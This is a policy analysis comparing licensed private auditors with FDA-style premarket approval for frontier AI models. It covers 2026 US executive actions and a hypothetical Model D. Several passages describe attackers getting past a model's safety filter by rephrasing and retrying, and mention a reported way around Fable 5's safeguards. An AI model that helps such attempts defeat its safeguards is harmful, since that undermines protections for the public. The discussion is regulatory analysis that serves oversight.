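The best argument for approval before release is that some mistakes, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model, cannot be undone. The main difficulty is deciding what evidence would prove a model safe. A drug company tests a product for a particular disease in a defined group of patients, but people use a general-purpose model for thousands of tasks, and some users will try to defeat its safeguards. An agency might never approve a model if it demanded proof of safety for every use, but it could miss dangerous uses if it tested only a few.

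An approval requirement could also protect large companies from competition. Khan compared evaluations and audits to a "tollbooth" that a startup would reach when it first built a sufficiently advanced model. The effect would depend on where Congress set the threshold and who paid for the review.

### The June 2026 executive order

The administration's position changed quickly that spring. Less than three months before the order, its national policy framework had urged Congress not to create a new federal body to write AI rules, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. After Hassett's remarks in May, the White House prepared to sign an order, then abruptly postponed it. President Trump signed a nearly identical version on June 2, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). CADE Project's *US executive order links AI innovation with cybersecurity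 and national security goals* cites reports that officials had dropped earlier proposals for stronger requirements.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) established a voluntary review focused on cybersecurity. Officials would develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could ask whether a model qualified and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", which the government would help choose.

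The order differs from the two earlier proposals mainly in being voluntary and in covering fewer risks.

| | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | OpenAI's proposal | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | Yes | Yes, for the most capable models | No |
| What would officials examine? | The likelihood of many kinds of incident | Abilities, safeguards and remaining risk | Ability to carry out cyberattacks |
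| Could a bad result block release? | No | No | No |
| Time limit | None | A deadline, after which the developer may release the model | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |

The order does not require safeguards to be adequate or risk to be acceptable. The NSA's threshold determines which models the government should see early, not which ones are safe enough to release. A model that is poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon might fall outside the review. The order also states that it does not authorise a mandatory system of licensing or advance approval.

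Officials had 60 days to work out the details. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) described continuing uncertainty about the process, the models it would cover and whether it was truly voluntary. The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework but did not release the document, the testing metrics or a start date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

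### Is the government preventing releases?

In the summary of its August blueprint, ARI made the more serious claim that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The part about unspecified criteria is well supported with respect to the public, since the White House had not disclosed its metrics, but developers that had seen the framework may have known more.

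The evidence that officials regularly prevented releases is much weaker. ARI's summary does not name a model, a company or a date. A month later, ARI (2026) and 27 other organisations asked the White House to publish the framework. They wrote, more cautiously, that the review included a power to deny or restrict public access, but did not claim that officials had used it.

The White House describes the framework as voluntary, and the order gives officials no power to block a model. A company might still delay a release after officials informally objected, so these facts do not disprove ARI's claim that this happens regularly. But the claim remains unproven without a record of such an objection or a statement from an affected developer, either of which would be much better evidence than ARI's general statement or the government's label.

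### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described its four layers of protection:

- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use.
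- An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees this work.

The controls must address cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from accessing computer systems in unintended ways. The accord covers more risks than the June order but creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves. The text suggests that Congress or agencies might eventually turn the commitments into law.

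The accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3, the companies met with the administration's AI task force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, and agreed to the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
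| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The companies have not agreed on a date for the auditors to finish their work, and they must hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor could spend that month studying a company's systems, but might not yet know what standards the controls must meet.

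A White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* uses the phrase "minimum internal standards", which suggests that each company will write its own standards. A company could then satisfy its auditor by following a lax standard, as it could under the state laws, so the audits would be closer to compliance audits than adequacy assessments.

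The result could be stricter if auditors took "working" to mean that the controls kept risk low. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards and best practices, which might narrow the differences between them. But the companies hire the auditors, an arrangement that produced many false reports in Gujarat, and the accord has no penalty for a weak standard or a lenient audit. A company that announced an audit and never arranged one might face a claim of deceptive business practices, but that claim would not address whether its safeguards were adequate.

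The task force may propose something more demanding. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) reported that the task force had 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities, so its findings should arrive in early 2027.

### What a developer can predict

A developer can be fairly confident that the June order neither requires it to submit a model nor authorises a fine for refusing. But it cannot easily predict how officials will respond if it refuses, or what they will want if it takes part.

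Even an informal request can be hard to reject. Suppose officials ask a developer to either add a $50 million safeguard or wait another month, which would lose it $300 million in sales to competitors. Adding the safeguard would be cheaper than waiting, even if the developer considered the safeguard useless. The developer could also release the model immediately, but it might not want to risk angering a government that buys AI services and regulates the industry.

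The timetable is uncertain too. The 30-day limit applies to government access before release to trusted partners, but the order does not limit how long those partners may have the model before the public does. If the government had access for the full 30 days and the partners for another 45, the public release would come after 75 days. A developer could not enforce even the 30-day limit through the order, which states that it creates no legal rights against the government.

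An informal objection would also be difficult to challenge. A court normally needs an agency decision to review and the reasons for it, but officials might provide neither when they ask a company to wait. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would at least require a written finding before a long suspension.

Large companies are likely to cope better with a secret review framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the biggest developers had read the framework, while the White House had largely left out open-source developers. A new developer without access to the framework or experience of dealing with officials may not learn of an objection until its model is ready.

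The government has good reason to keep its test questions secret, but not to hide the timetable, the capabilities that trigger a review, or which official makes the final decision. The coalition that wrote to Trump asked for this kind of information, while accepting that some details might need to remain confidential. Publishing this information would help developers plan a release, but they could not tell whether their safeguards were good enough unless the government also explained what it expected them to achieve.

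## One AI model under licensed auditors and under premarket approval

The FRONTIER Act and an FDA-style law could apply the same safety test to the same model and still treat it very differently. Suppose a very large developer has trained Model D, which helps biologists design experiments. The model would produce $12 billion in benefits a year, but without safeguards it would also substantially help a novice make a dangerous virus.

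The developer's new filter blocked 1,980 of 2,000 dangerous requests, or 99 percent, in the developer's tests. Based on this result, the developer estimates a 0.5 percent annual chance that someone will use Model D to cause a $1 trillion disaster, which is an expected loss of $5 billion a year.

The tests missed a weakness, because an attacker can rephrase a blocked request and try again. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is:

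1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

Once repeated attempts are counted, the annual chance of disaster is 2 percent, and the expected loss of $20 billion exceeds the benefits. The developer could reduce this risk by cutting off users after ten blocked requests and checking identities so that those users cannot open new accounts. An attacker's chance of success would fall to about 10 percent, and the annual chance of disaster to 0.4 percent. Model D would then pass the FRONTIER Act's benefit–risk test. The comparison below assumes that Congress gives an approval agency the same test.

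### Release under the FRONTIER Act

The developer would decide for itself whether to release Model D. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' bill, it would have to publish a report on the model, including its risk assessments, by the day of release. Sexton (2026) objected in *Check Before Launch* that the bill never requires an auditor or an official to decide before release whether to block a model. The developer's IVO might notice the weakness early, but the developer would not have to wait for its opinion.

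If the IVO had last reported a month before release, its next report might not arrive until Model D had been on sale for five months. Suppose the IVO then tests the filter with attackers who retry, finds the safeguards inadequate and recommends the cut-off and identity checks. The developer promises to add them within two months, so the public uses, for up to seven months, a model that fails the test.

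If the developer refused, it would face bad publicity but no fine for the refusal itself. A 2 percent annual chance of disaster might not be imminent enough for an emergency order.

### Release under premarket approval

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving advanced AI models, describes how an application could work. Most of the steps come from aircraft type certification, but like the FDA's system, the proposal would forbid sale without approval.

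- Before training, the developer describes the model, its timetable, the abilities it expects and its security measures, and the agency authorises training.
- During training, the agency lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment to test each one.
- After training, the developer runs the experiments and the agency checks the results.
- If the model passes, the agency issues a document stating the conditions of release and the developer's continuing duties.

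For Model D, the agency might ask for a trial comparing novices who use the model without its filter with novices who have only the internet. It might also ask for outside specialists to attack the filter and for evidence that the model helps biologists. Its staff would then question the results. They might ask whether the filter works in other languages and what happens when an attacker rephrases a request.

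The developer has no good answer to the second question, so the agency refuses approval and explains why in a letter. The developer adds the cut-off and identity checks, repeats the test and wins approval seven months after it first applied. An agency could also fail to ask the right question, but if it does ask, the developer has to answer before it can earn anything from the model.

### What the delay costs

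Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how often developers would otherwise release models with such flaws.

| Model D's safeguards | Monthly benefits | Expected monthly loss | Net monthly effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter | $1bn | $1.67bn | −$0.67bn |
| Filter, cut-off and identity checks | $1bn | $0.33bn | +$0.67bn |

Keeping a sound model off the market for a month does society as much harm as leaving the flawed one on sale for a month. If approval and an auditor's correction each took seven months, approval would do better only if more than half of models had this kind of flaw. If the agency could review and correct a model in three months while the auditor still took seven, approval would do better if more than about 21 percent of models had the flaw.

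These figures assume that both reviewers find the flaw and that the prospect of review does not make developers more careful. They also assume that the developer can fix the model after release. If the developer had published the weights, the IVO's advice would come too late, and the case for premarket approval would be much stronger.

### A danger discovered three months after release

Suppose instead that Model D had sound safeguards from the start. Three months after release, outside researchers discover that, when connected to common laboratory software, the model can guide a novice through a step experts had thought too difficult. The estimated annual chance of disaster rises to 3 percent, and the expected loss to $30 billion.

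The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would probably not apply, because it covers stolen weights, actual harm, loss of control and certain deception by a model, but not the discovery of a dangerous ability. The IVO's seven-day deadline for a supplemental report would start only when the IVO concluded that its earlier finding no longer held. The bill does not expressly require the developer to tell its IVO what it has learned.

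If the risk were imminent, the Secretary of Commerce could issue a narrow emergency order, such as one that suspended help with biology but left the rest of the model available.

An approval agency could tighten the conditions of release or withdraw its approval. Under US drug law, withdrawal ordinarily requires notice and a chance for a hearing, although the health secretary can suspend a drug immediately if it poses an imminent hazard. The two systems are more alike after release than before it, because under both the model stays on sale until somebody acts. The agency's staff would already know the model, but they might be reluctant to admit that their review had missed something.

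The government has already suspended a model after release without using either system. On June 12, 2026, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The company could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* traced the order to a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

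Anthropic considered the weakness minor and argued that recalling models for such flaws would essentially halt new releases across the industry. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument shows why a recall power needs a threshold, because every current model could be recalled if any successful attack were enough.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and access returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although no statute establishes an approval process for AI models. Sexton complained that the administration did not explain its decision or what had made the model safe.

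Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could sue if officials restricted its model over an imminent catastrophic risk without following the bill's emergency procedure. But officials might reply that they acted for another reason, such as limiting foreign access. The bill's hearing might not have helped Anthropic much either, because the Secretary would have up to 30 days to decide and the suspension lasted only 19 days.

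### The two systems compared

| Question | FRONTIER Act | FDA-style approval |
|---|---|---|
| What does the reviewer judge? | The developer's framework, practices and safeguards | A particular model and its proposed uses |
| Who judges? | An IVO that the developer chooses and pays | Agency staff |
| When? | At least every six months, often after release | Before release, and again after major changes |
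| Who must prove what? | The developer need not prove safety before release; the Secretary must justify an emergency order at a hearing | The developer must prove that the model passes the test |
| What if nobody decides? | The model can go on sale and stay there | The model stays off the market |
| Do published reasons build precedent? | Developers publish redacted reports, but one IVO's reasoning does not bind another | Only if the agency publishes its decisions; it would then have to explain departures from them |
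| Can the developer go to court? | Yes, over a final emergency order; probably not over an IVO's opinion | Yes, over a final refusal |
| Who is liable for a catastrophe? | The developer; the IVO only for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury | The developer, unless the statute protects approved models; the agency would usually be immune |

The rule for what happens when a regulator doesn't decide in time can change even within one system. The 1938 drug law gave the FDA 60 days to block a drug, after which the company could ordinarily sell it. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide, which causes birth defects, off the American market by repeatedly asking for more information. In 1962 Congress required the FDA to approve a drug before it could be sold. OpenAI's proposal to let developers release a model if the government misses its deadline would apply something like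 the 1938 rule to AI.

The effect of FDA approval on liability also varies. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that premarket approval of a medical device blocks most state-law claims that the device was unsafe. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), it allowed a patient to sue over a drug's warnings even though the FDA had approved the label. Legislators writing an AI statute would have to choose between these approaches or leave the choice to the courts.

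### Vague test or institutional design?

The vague benefit–risk test would cause much the same difficulty under either system. An IVO and an agency would both have to decide which estimate to believe, 0.5 or 2 percent, which benefits to count, and over how many years. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found a notable lack of stable scientific consensus about how to manage such risks, and replacing the auditor with an official would not create that consensus.

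The release date and the burden of proof, by contrast, depend on the institution. Suppose Congress replaced the test with a clear 1 percent limit on the annual chance of disaster, but no experiment could show whether Model D met it. The developer could still sell the model under the FRONTIER Act but not under premarket approval.

Inconsistent decisions arise both because the vague test allows several defensible answers and because using several IVOs makes it more likely that similar developers will receive different ones. A single agency could adopt one method for everyone, but its mistakes would then affect every developer.

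A single agency could also abuse its power. The Cato Institute (2026), which favours limited government, warned that an FDA for AI would probably punish companies that are out of political favour. Sexton thought that private auditors might reduce political interference, but noted that the FRONTIER Act leaves the power to restrict a model with the Secretary of Commerce.

### Updates, internal use and scarce experts

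Frequent updates are easier to handle under the FRONTIER Act, because the IVO judges the developer's practices as a whole. The developer could change Model D every month without permission, and would have to publish a new report only for a substantial modification. Under premarket approval, if an agency took three months to review each monthly update, newer versions would replace most updates before the agency decided on them.

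The FDA faces a similar problem with medical devices that use generative AI. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* describes options the agency raised in August 2026, including repeating the original tests after a change and agreeing on planned changes in advance. An AI agency could use these options for routine updates. Neither would work well for an update that gave a model an unexpected ability, since the original tests might not measure it.

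Internal use is a bigger gap in an approval system that covers only sales. A developer could use Model D for its own research throughout the seven-month review. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that such use can shape later models out of public view, and that companies may avoid rules by calling it research. *Certified Safe* proposes requiring permission before training, which would narrow the gap, but it lists unauthorised internal use among the main enforcement difficulties.

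The FRONTIER Act covers internal use directly. Large developers would also have to send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, ordinarily every three months. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposed that such reports cover a model's capabilities, how the company uses it, its safeguards and who oversees it.

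Both systems need people who understand advanced models and biological weapons. Sexton judged CAISI's $15 million budget too small for systematic assessments. Private auditors may be able to pay specialists more, but they would have more trouble getting classified information about biological threats. Even government testers would need security clearances and data-sharing arrangements that, as Khan pointed out, do not yet exist in usable form.

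### Mixed designs

In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a framework in which private evaluators would assess models and a government agency could act on the results. One of its options would let the agency seek fines, block a developer's further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, the framework might require the agency to go to court for these remedies and to act only on listed violations, such as a poor evaluation or a finding that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe.

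If an evaluator found the weakness in Model D's filter, the agency could act on that finding, whereas an IVO can only recommend a correction. But if a qualified evaluator with enough time and access missed the weakness, the agency could not act on its own view of the risk. A developer's report of significant risk would also count as a violation, so an honest developer might be penalized when a less candid one would not. To limit leniency, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Following the rules would not protect a developer from lawsuits.

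Under another design, an agency would approve safety frameworks and private laboratories would do the testing. The agency might require every developer to test its filter against attackers who retry, and set a maximum success rate for those attackers. A licensed laboratory would test Model D before release, and the developer could sell the model if it passed. If the laboratory found an ability that the framework did not cover, the agency would have to decide what to do.

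The laboratory would mostly be measuring, so the agency could catch false results by repeating some of the tests, as the researchers did in Gujarat. The agency would still have to justify the success rate it chose. To tighten a binding limit, it would ordinarily have to go through public notice and comment, which might not finish before the next model is released.

Congress could also keep the FRONTIER Act's auditors but require an IVO to clear each model before release. Sexton considered IVOs a possible alternative to CAISI for this role. Developers would have an even stronger reason to look for a lenient auditor. Under *Consumers' Research*, the Under Secretary would probably need the power to overrule IVOs.

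A narrower option would require government approval only for releases that a developer cannot reverse. The developer could offer Model D through its own servers under an IVO's supervision, but would need the agency's permission to publish the weights. The agency would review fewer models and could concentrate on those that could not be corrected later.
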